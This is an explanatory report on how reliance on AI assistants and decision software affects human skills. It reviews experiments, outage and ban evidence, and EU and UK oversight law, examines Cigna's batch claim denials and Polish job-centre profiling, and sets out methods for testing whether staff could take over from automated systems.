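Experienced engineers also have to keep learning, because new libraries appear constantly. An engineer who leaves each new library to AI could keep all her old skills and still be unable, five years later, to repair a product built largely from libraries she never learned. The Finnish accountant who stopped paying attention during training on new tax rules fell behind in much the same way.

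The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would have had in a job. They used a chat assistant that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which can carry out whole tasks with less human involvement.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for those who had appeared on the team lists for two elite programming competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper attributes this exception to the qualifying process, which it says selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than as a substitute for it. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so the slower learners may have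 turned to it because they were already finding the problems hard.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested whether people do worse on school-level tasks immediately after using AI. The 1,222 participants, recruited online, solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with the help of an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

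| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first test | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the repeat, they used a short test beforehand to exclude people who could not do fractions, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems in the repeat could be due to chance.

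Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels like more effort to people who have become used to instant answers. But even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers would explain the rest.

The AI users may simply have missed a warm-up, rather than lost an ability in a quarter of an hour. The comparison group had just practised on 5 to 12 similar problems without help, while many of the AI users had practised very little. It was also hard to tell a lost skill from a changed habit among the Polish endoscopists.

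Here too, results varied with how people used the assistant. In the repeat, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, and those who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

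Participants received the same pay whether they solved a problem, got it wrong or skipped it. At work, a manager would soon object if an adjuster skipped every fifth claim. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the next day.

### Showing people how they use AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used an assistant without restricting it. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for more. The 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone.

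Some participants saw a short message after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It did not tell them to use AI less. Other participants earned points based on how much help they took. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

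| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Final test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both results are fragile. They passed the researchers' planned one-sided significance tests, which can detect only an improvement, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio for solving a test problem runs from 0.98 to 2.33, where 1 means no effect.

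The feedback messages seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people without feedback also asked for the next answer 70% of the time, compared with 56% of the time for people with feedback. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but there was no sign that they learned more.

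An insurer could try something similar by telling an adjuster, after each batch of claims, how many payments she had approved without opening the photographs. This would be cheap, but it might encourage her to open photographs without looking at them, so the insurer would still have to test her without the software.

### An experiment that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no loss after they took AI away. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria, from a short report and proposing a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

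AI greatly improved the emails. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the cause of the problem without AI and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material. People who had used AI did no worse than the others. Those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

These questions were about the case that participants had just worked on. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it to the boss, much as an adjuster could explain a $6,200 payment that her software had calculated. No participant had to diagnose a second business alone. Cruces and colleagues present the questions as a check on whether people had merely handed the work to the AI, not as a general test of skill.

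Effort also mattered in this experiment. People who relied heavily on AI wrote good emails even when they put in little effort, but those who engaged with the task did much better on the later questions.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ less than their headlines suggest. Maier and colleagues found no significant harm from AI alone, but their estimate, a loss of 3 percentage points, was imprecise. Their data are compatible with a small gain or with a loss of 6 points, which is what Liu and colleagues found in their repeat experiment.

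Their assistant also made it less tempting to hand over the work. Fewer than 40% of the people who had AI without feedback or points ever asked for a complete answer. Participants also knew from the start that they would take a test alone, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning. People may practise differently when they expect to need the skill. If so, an employer could benefit just from announcing unaided tests.

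The later tests also measured different things. Liu and colleagues gave participants new problems, Shen and Tamkin asked about concepts, and Cruces and colleagues asked about a case that participants had already seen. An outage is most like Liu and colleagues' test, since the next claim or program will be new.

AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who could use an AI assistant while learning scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. These groups were again self-selected.

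People seem to keep or gain skill when they use AI to understand a task, but not when they use it to avoid the task. Almost all of these results fit this pattern, but most of the evidence comes from comparing people who chose different approaches. The main exception is the feedback experiment, in which researchers assigned the messages at random, but the effect on later performance was uncertain.

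None of the experiments had some programmers approve AI code for months while others wrote their own, and then asked both groups to write a program unaided, so there is no direct evidence that approving code preserves the ability to write it. The existing evidence gives some reason to expect that careful questioning helps people understand code, but little reason to expect any benefit from just clicking to approve it.

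### Four days without AI

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to stop using them for four working days and keep a diary. The ten people in the analysis included six students, a junior developer and a DJ. They wrote 200 entries in total about moments when they wanted to use AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

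Most participants kept working, but more slowly. They went back to ordinary search engines and found it tiring to think of the right keywords. Some worked overtime, and others accepted lower standards. One graduate student stopped trying to write perfect English in messages to her professor. Participants put off several tasks until the study was over.

Some participants asked colleagues for help, though they worried about being a burden, and two found people more useful than AI. Participants said they understood their work better when they had to follow the reasoning themselves.

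The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study during a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The developer's account could describe deskilling or never-skilling, but the student's clearly describes never-skilling.

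All ten said that AI had held back their skills, but nobody tested those skills, and the researchers had deliberately chosen people who depended on AI. Oh and colleagues also caution against treating every difficulty as a loss of skill, since people had organised their work around instant help. Someone who plans a day's work expecting AI to do half of it will fall behind without it, however skilled she is.

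### Outages, bans and switching

Access to AI can also end without anyone's consent. NYU Tandon's *What Happens at Work When the AI Goes Away?* (2026) describes a planning exercise by Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha, who list budget cuts, outages, privacy rules, regulators' decisions and disputes with suppliers as possible causes. In one of their scenarios, a junior analyst has spent two years reviewing risk assessments drafted by AI. When an audit leads her employer to suspend the system, she struggles to write them herself. This fictional case matches the failure that critics of required review predict.

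Much less detail is available about what users did in real outages. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Oh and colleagues cite news coverage of how heavily workers had come to rely on such tools. That coverage is evidence that the outage inconvenienced people, but it doesn't show how well they worked without the tools. A year later, the Microsoft outage affected some services involving Claude.

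Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provides slightly better, though older, evidence. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. After the ban, experienced users' productivity lead over less experienced users grew. Beginners may have been less able to work alone, or ChatGPT may simply have been helping them more. ChatGPT had been available for only a few months, so the ban provides little evidence about whether skills fade over years.

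A content creator in the diary study preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking a person when she wanted a second opinion. This was her ordinary habit, not a response to an outage, and one person's habit can't show whether most users switch to another company's model during an outage.

When an AI model becomes unavailable, programmers should be able to switch to another more easily than most workers, because a rival model can read the same code. An insurer's claims software may depend on its own price database and links to payment systems, which a general chatbot could not quickly replace. But a programmer's employer may not allow her to paste its code into another service, or that service may rely on the same failed network.

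Programmers can often wait, too, because when a coding assistant goes down, the software they have already built usually keeps running and only new work stops. They mainly need to write code urgently without the assistant if their product breaks during the outage, which could happen if both depend on the same cloud provider. They would then have to find the fault first, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who had used AI fell furthest behind in debugging.

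## Legally required sign-off, and review without examination

Google's engineers approve AI-written code because their employer wants them to. The law requires a person to take part in some other decisions. Such a law can keep staff able to take over only if it makes them use the skills they would need without the system.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess who qualifies for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, the supplier must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

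- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- stop the system safely

The list does not include doing the task without the system. Overriding comes closest, because an official who rejects the system's answer usually has to supply another. But a benefits officer who noticed that the system had counted one month's wages twice could correct the entry and let the system recalculate, overriding the wrong answer without working out the benefit herself.

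The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face on street cameras. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Confirming matches gives them practice at comparing two faces, but not at finding a face in a crowd.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. "Competence" could be read generously to include being able to decide the case alone, but the text doesn't include this. The organisation must also suspend a system if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, but Article 26 doesn't require it to plan who will do the work afterwards.

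Neither article applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged older system for years without following either article.

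The 2026 regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it relaxed the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Even the stricter version concerned knowing how to use AI, not being able to work without it. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could recommend testing overseers with the system switched off.

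### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

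Human intervention on request could keep a few people in practice. If policyholders contested 5% of an insurer's decisions, some adjusters would decide those claims from the original files, but the insurer would need only enough adjusters to handle that share. They would mainly see claims that the software had refused or underpaid, and few that it had overpaid. Article 22 also does not require them to set the software's figure aside.

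An organisation can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in every decision, so regulators have had to explain how much that person must do. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions. If someone accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the EDPS considers the decision equivalent to an automated one. The EDPS does not present the paper as an interpretation of the law.

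British guidance is more specific. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the test of "meaningful human involvement" into British law. The EU may also revise its rules. White & Case reports that the proposed GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

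These standards rule out rubber-stamping and encourage careful checking. They are meant to protect the person affected by the decision, so they don't require the reviewer to be able to make the decision without the system. An adjuster could satisfy the British guidance by checking every $6,200 recommendation against the file, without ever pricing a floor from scratch.

### Exit plans for banks and insurers

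The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires a firm to have an exit strategy if it relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function. The firm must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

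This comes much closer than anything in Article 14 to meeting the requirements of the fallback argument. An exit test might have helped the Finnish accounting firm, because comparing the old and new systems on one client's books could have exposed the missing step before the switch.

But the law leaves firms free to choose their fallback. A bank could comply by arranging for a second supplier to take over its loan assessments, even if none of its employees could assess a loan by hand. That may be sensible, and it directly challenges the claim that only practised staff can provide a fallback. A second supplier is less useful if both suppliers could fail together, or if an authority orders firms to stop using that kind of system. The exit duty covers only outside suppliers, so a bank that built its own software would have to rely on the act's separate rules on business continuity.

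### Cigna's batches of denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, used internal documents and interviews with former employees to show how little such review could involve. Cigna's software, PxDx, checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which the insurer accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial.

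Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. Spending five minutes on each of that doctor's claims would have taken about 10,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 30 doctors for the two months.

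Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal, so the doctors would seldom have learned of their mistakes. One patient who appealed was a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An independent reviewer then found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna also disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds. It says its doctors, before approving a denial, looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage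 policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

If Cigna is right, its doctors did check the claims, but only against a written policy. That is a narrower task than judging from a patient's history whether she needed the test.

No court has yet decided which account is accurate. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits and removed half of the original plaintiffs for lack of standing. The judge allowed the patients to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, the two sides proposed that by March 2027 they would finish arguing over whether the case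 can proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Cigna might not need its doctors' skills if PxDx failed, because it could pay some claims without review, which requires no medical judgement. It paid every claim for a test for nerve damage this way before adding the test to the PxDx list. It expected the change to produce more than 17,800 extra denials and save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per denied claim. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial processed the usual way, by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. During an outage, paying these claims could therefore be cheaper than having doctors examine them.

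### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles. According to GISWatch, a clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers, and the program scored each one from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. The legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the third group, whom the system classed as lacking "employment potential", were shut out of most employment programmes.

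Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The group's explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

A low rate of changes is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than Cigna's signing times, because a clerk might have thought about each profile and agreed with it. She might also have influenced the result earlier, when she entered the answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 set answers. If a clerk picked a different one to get a fairer profile, the figures would not include it as a change.

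Even so, the clerks' daily work had changed. They still had to interview people, but they no longer had to judge from the answers which kind of help would suit each person. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis, so job centres had to work without it again. Comparing how well clerks matched people with help before 2014 and after 2019 could reveal a loss of skill that the share of profiles they changed in between cannot show.

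### Can better conditions make review real?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies still make it easier to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person appears to be in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility.

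Green's argument is about harm to the public, but a required signature could create the same false sense of security about whether people can take over from the automated system. An insurer with 40 adjusters approving payments might count all 40 as able to do so.

One reply is that review fails because organisations give reviewers too little time, authority or training, and that organisations can change this. The Polish research supports part of this reply. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) objects that earlier work focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected caseworkers' working conditions. Her study of the job centres found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how clerks oversaw the system. The EDPS also notes that people may hesitate to override a system if they fear the consequences of being wrong.

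At Cigna's reported pace, lack of time alone would explain why nobody examined the claims. But giving reviewers more time and authority may not be enough. In the mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who were free to disagree. Changing the workflow, for instance by having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the system's, may help more than telling them to be careful.

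Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. Someone who believes that training and authority make review effective should be able to accept this demand for evidence. But an agency could meet it by showing that its reviewers catch errors, even if they couldn't do the work without the algorithm. If the agency concluded that human review was useless and relied on vetting the algorithm in advance, its staff would get no practice unless it arranged some separately.

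At Cigna and the Polish job centres, people could meet the review requirement while barely looking at the case, which is evidence against the assumption that required review exercises a skill. Neither example shows whether anyone lost a skill. A doctor who signed 60,000 denials in a month may also have examined other claims in full and kept the skill. Only testing the doctor without the software's verdict could show whether this happened.

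## How to measure whether staff could take over

To measure whether staff could take over from decision software, an organisation has to have them decide at least a few cases without it. Organisations usually know how long staff have worked there, how often reviewers override the software and how accurate the final decisions are, and they can ask staff whether they feel ready. This information is easy to collect and can seem to show whether staff could manage alone, but none of it measures how well they perform without the software.

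### Why the usual signs mislead

People who have stopped doing a task altogether know that they are out of practice. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that experts who work with AI may not realize this, because they still do the task every day and have stopped doing only some of the thinking. A surgeon whose AI assistant helps her choose techniques and navigate the anatomy sees her operations succeed, and may never ask how well she would do alone. The article is theoretical and reports no data.

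Experiments give some support to the idea that staff can't reliably judge for themselves whether they could take over. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to help answer 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. However, they were judging how well they had done with AI, not how they would do without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) comes closer to testing that, because its participants solved puzzles from the board game Othello with an assistant and then without one. Neither their confidence nor their rating of their own skill beforehand predicted how well they did alone.

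Most of these people were not experts in the task. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on doctors, concludes that self-assessment can be reasonably accurate but has systematic errors, so doctors also need outside feedback. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), it is still untested whether using AI makes people permanently misjudge their abilities. Asking staff whether they could take over is therefore of some use, but a manager cannot tell whose answer is wrong.

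Staff may also misreport how much they practise. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who could choose whether to use AI on a task used it significantly more often than stated preferences had suggested. An employer should measure unaided work with the software's logs, not a survey.

Years of service are a poor guide to whether staff could take over because recent practice matters more, at least for pilots flying by hand. US rules reflect this by requiring airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days, however many hours they have flown. An adjuster with 20 years' service may have spent the last five only approving automated decisions.

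A low override rate can mean that the software is seldom wrong, that staff no longer notice when it is, or that they notice and defer anyway. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of prescribing in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong automated advice in about 5% of cases. They had the skill, but a log of final decisions would show only that they agreed with the software.

Staff accuracy with the system on is usually high, but it can overstate how well they would do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a predictor by giving 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. Predictions of final, unaided scores based on the middle period were too high by an average of 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute for people who had used the AI,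 and too low by 0.15 for the others. These errors were modest, since final scores averaged between 3 and 4, but overestimating people who have relied on help is dangerous because they could seem readier to take over than they are.

The groups were about equally accurate in the final phase, but people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI. A test that recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference. In an outage, staff who were slower by the same proportion would handle almost a fifth fewer cases a day.

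An organisation can catch nearly all errors while its automated system works, yet miss most of them when the system fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulate organisations that buy checking software of varying quality and then decide how much practice to pay for. The organisation with the best software catches 99.3% of errors while the software works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. The one with the weakest software catches 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures depend on values that Gan and Gan assumed, so they are not forecasts, but they show how a manager who ranked departments by everyday accuracy could put the least prepared first.

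### Four tests

Four kinds of test measure something more useful. Each needs a baseline from before the system arrives.

| Test | What it can show | Main weakness | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random live cases without the software | Speed and accuracy on ordinary work | The right answer often stays unknown | The same measures on ordinary cases |
| Replayed cases with known answers | Accuracy, including on rare cases | Covers only the kinds of error in the set | Scores on a comparable set |
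| Switch-off of a whole department | Fallback capacity | Customers may suffer delays and mistakes | Cases handled per day, and by how many people |
| Timed recovery | How long staff need to regain their skill | Takes a group off the software for weeks | The level they have to regain |

In the live test, the software hides its answer on a few cases. Singh and colleagues suggest measuring skill this way, or from cases that people have to handle because the AI has failed. Those failures are a less reliable measure, since software often fails on unusual cases. The live test uses randomly selected cases because adjusters who choose their own may pick easy ones. The software can still calculate its answer in the background, so that a colleague can compare the two answers before the insurer pays any money. This check protects policyholders, though an adjuster who knows about it may take less care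 than she would in a real outage.

Replayed cases can be used to test staff because the correct answers are already known, just as examiners using a reactor simulator know the fault because they chose it. If real errors are rare, the organisation can plant some in files it has already verified. Gan and Gan point out that this measures only how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They also recommend choosing cases like those staff would face during an interruption. For example, if an insurer withdrew its software because it could not handle a new type of policy, staff would have to handle those policies themselves.

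The score has to include false alarms. Suppose one adjuster catches 50% of inflated claims and wrongly queries 5% of honest ones, while a colleague catches 79% and wrongly queries 20%. He may be better at spotting inflated claims, or just quicker to query. Gan and Gan use a standard measure called *d′* ("d-prime") to separate skill from caution:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly queried)

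Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The first adjuster scores 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.65. Her colleague scores 0.81 − (−0.84), also about 1.65. They are equally skilled, but he is more willing to bother honest policyholders.

If the same people also work through similar cases with the software on, the difference in their results shows how much the software adds. Running the software alone on those cases shows whether it has got worse without anyone noticing, which could give an organisation early warning that it will need its staff to take over.

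Managers can test the department as a whole by turning the software off for a day and counting how many cases staff complete and how many they get right. Hospitals run similar downtime drills for their records systems. The exercise also reveals problems unrelated to skill, such as files that nobody can open or adjusters who have no authority to pay.

An announced switch-off shows roughly the best a department can do, because with a week's notice staff can look up old manuals and managers can cancel leave. An unannounced one is closer to a real outage but riskier for customers, so it is suitable only where cases can wait a few hours or managers can restore the system at once. A department that does well with notice and badly without it may mainly need better instructions rather than more practice.

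*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a checklist for organisations that have withdrawn an AI system. One question is whether staff could now do the earlier task competently without it. The evidence to collect includes error rates in manual work, interviews with operators and a record of each staff member's abilities. This evidence is sensible to collect, but an organisation that first checks after the withdrawal can no longer turn the software back on if staff can't do the task.

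Timed recovery means keeping a small group off the software for longer and testing them repeatedly, perhaps daily at first and then weekly, until they reach their old level or stop improving. If their skill returns in two days, the organisation can probably get through a week-long outage. If it takes a year, as it may have for the Finnish accountants, the skill won't help in an outage, and the organisation would need outside help if the software were withdrawn.

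Gan and Gan use recovery time to set a target for staff skill. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month without practice, and retraining that begins when the system fails takes four months to have any effect. Staff who start at exactly the required level will fall to 90%, 81% and then 73% of it before the retraining helps. To stay above the requirement throughout, they have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the required level. The figures are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that people get no practice during the interruption. Gan and Gan acknowledge that adjusters who spent those months settling claims by hand would need a smaller margin, because the work itself would be practice.

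### Baselines and comparison groups

A baseline alone may not be enough, because people often get better at a test with practice. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the 75 people who never requested help nearly doubled their speed score, from 2.03 in the first phase to 3.86 in the last. If adjusters take a similar test every year and their scores stay level, growing familiarity with the test could be hiding a loss of skill.

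A comparison group shows how much scores change for reasons other than the software, such as practice, a busy winter or a new type of claim. Gan and Gan propose giving the software to teams one after another in random order and testing all of them, with the software off, throughout the roll-out. The teams still waiting for the software serve as the comparison group. The Polish colonoscopy study had a baseline but no comparison group, which makes its result hard to interpret.

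Many organisations already use the software and have no baseline. If they started testing now, they would notice any further decline, but not how much skill staff had already lost. New recruits from a company without such software could provide a rough comparison.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a colonoscopy department wants to be able to detect a fall in unaided detection as large as the one reported in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It accepts a 5% risk of concluding that the rate has changed when it has not, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (80% *power*). The number of examinations it needs in each period is roughly

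n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The middle part reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. The last part divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a small decline takes a great many examinations. A fall of 3 percentage points would take about 3,400 in each period.

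The 19 doctors in the Polish study performed 795 unaided examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, or about 42 each. At that rate, the whole group would need just over three months to reach 820 examinations, but a single doctor would need almost five years, which is too long for her result to be of much use in planning for an outage.

With only 100 examinations in each period, a doctor's detection rate would have to fall from 28.4% to about 13% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, one experienced doctor found polyps in 78 of 216 examinations before using AI and in 74 of 260 after it was removed. This fall of more than 7 percentage points is larger than the Polish one, but chance could still explain it. Among 13 doctors, chance alone will fairly often produce one such drop, so a hospital that sent this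 doctor for retraining might be responding to random variation rather than a loss of skill.

Replayed cases are more efficient, because the organisation can choose a set in which half the files contain an error and have everyone judge the same files. But testing individuals is still hard. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 files with errors and 100 without would measure the first adjuster's d′ of 1.65 with a standard error of about 0.25. If she still wrongly queried 5% of honest claims, her true detection rate could be between about 31% and 69%. At 15 minutes a file, the test would take her 50 hours.

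An annual test could identify someone who can no longer do the job, but not someone who is slightly worse than last year. These tests are therefore most useful for tracking a department's skills over time. For individuals, managers can use them as a rough safety check and to give staff practice.

### Skilled staff and too many cases

The organisation also needs enough staff to take over, which even perfect scores on all these cases would not show. Suppose an insurer's software decides 10,000 claims a day and a person spends one minute checking each decision. The checking takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days. If deciding a claim without the software takes 15 minutes, the same claims need 2,500 hours, or about 313 people.

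Even if none of the 21 reviewers had lost any skill, they could decide only 672 claims a day by hand, so the insurer's fallback capacity would be under 7% of its daily claims. A five-day outage would leave more than 46,000 claims undecided.

Required review could then slow the recovery. Once the software was running again, it might decide the whole backlog overnight, but the 21 reviewers would still have to check every decision. They can check at most 10,080 claims a day, only 80 more than arrive. Without overtime, extra staff or a temporary exemption, clearing the backlog would take more than two years.

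The insurer therefore needs *triage* rules for which claims people handle first during an outage. Suppose 500 of each day's claims are urgent, perhaps because a family has nowhere to sleep. Adjusters who take claims in the order they arrive will reach about 34 of the urgent ones on the first day. If they take urgent claims first, they can decide all 500 and have time left over. Doubling their speed without triage would get them to only about 67, so in this example triage matters far more than any realistic improvement in skill.

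The rule has to work without the software, though. If someone had to read each claim for a minute to see whether it was urgent, sorting would take all 21 people the whole day. The insurer needs to already have this information in a form that a simple filter can use, such as a box on the claim form for people who cannot live at home. Managers also have to decide in advance what happens to the other claims. They might pay small ones automatically, recover any overpayments later, and let most of the rest wait.

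Gan and Gan also suggest that staff could query more cases, as the less cautious adjuster did, and so catch more errors without becoming more skilled. During an outage, an insurer might do this for large payments, which are hard to recover. But every query adds work for people already short of time.

Triage also affects what the insurer should test. Urgent claims may be harder than average and take longer than 15 minutes, so staff might be able to handle well under 672 claims. The insurer should mainly replay the kinds of claim that the triage rules would send to staff in an outage, which might be burst pipes and house fires rather than stolen bicycles.

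### Audits by liability insurers

An organisation has little reason to publish a poor result, so clients and regulators may want someone else to check. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) considers whether liability insurers could do the checking. Some insurers have begun to cover mistakes made by AI, while others have started to exclude them from general policies.

In Bauer's model, clients of firms such as radiology groups and auditors can no longer judge competence from a well-written report, because AI could have written it. A firm can instead show its competence by promising to pay damages whenever an AI error gets past its staff. The promise costs less for firms whose staff still catch such errors, because they have to pay damages less often.

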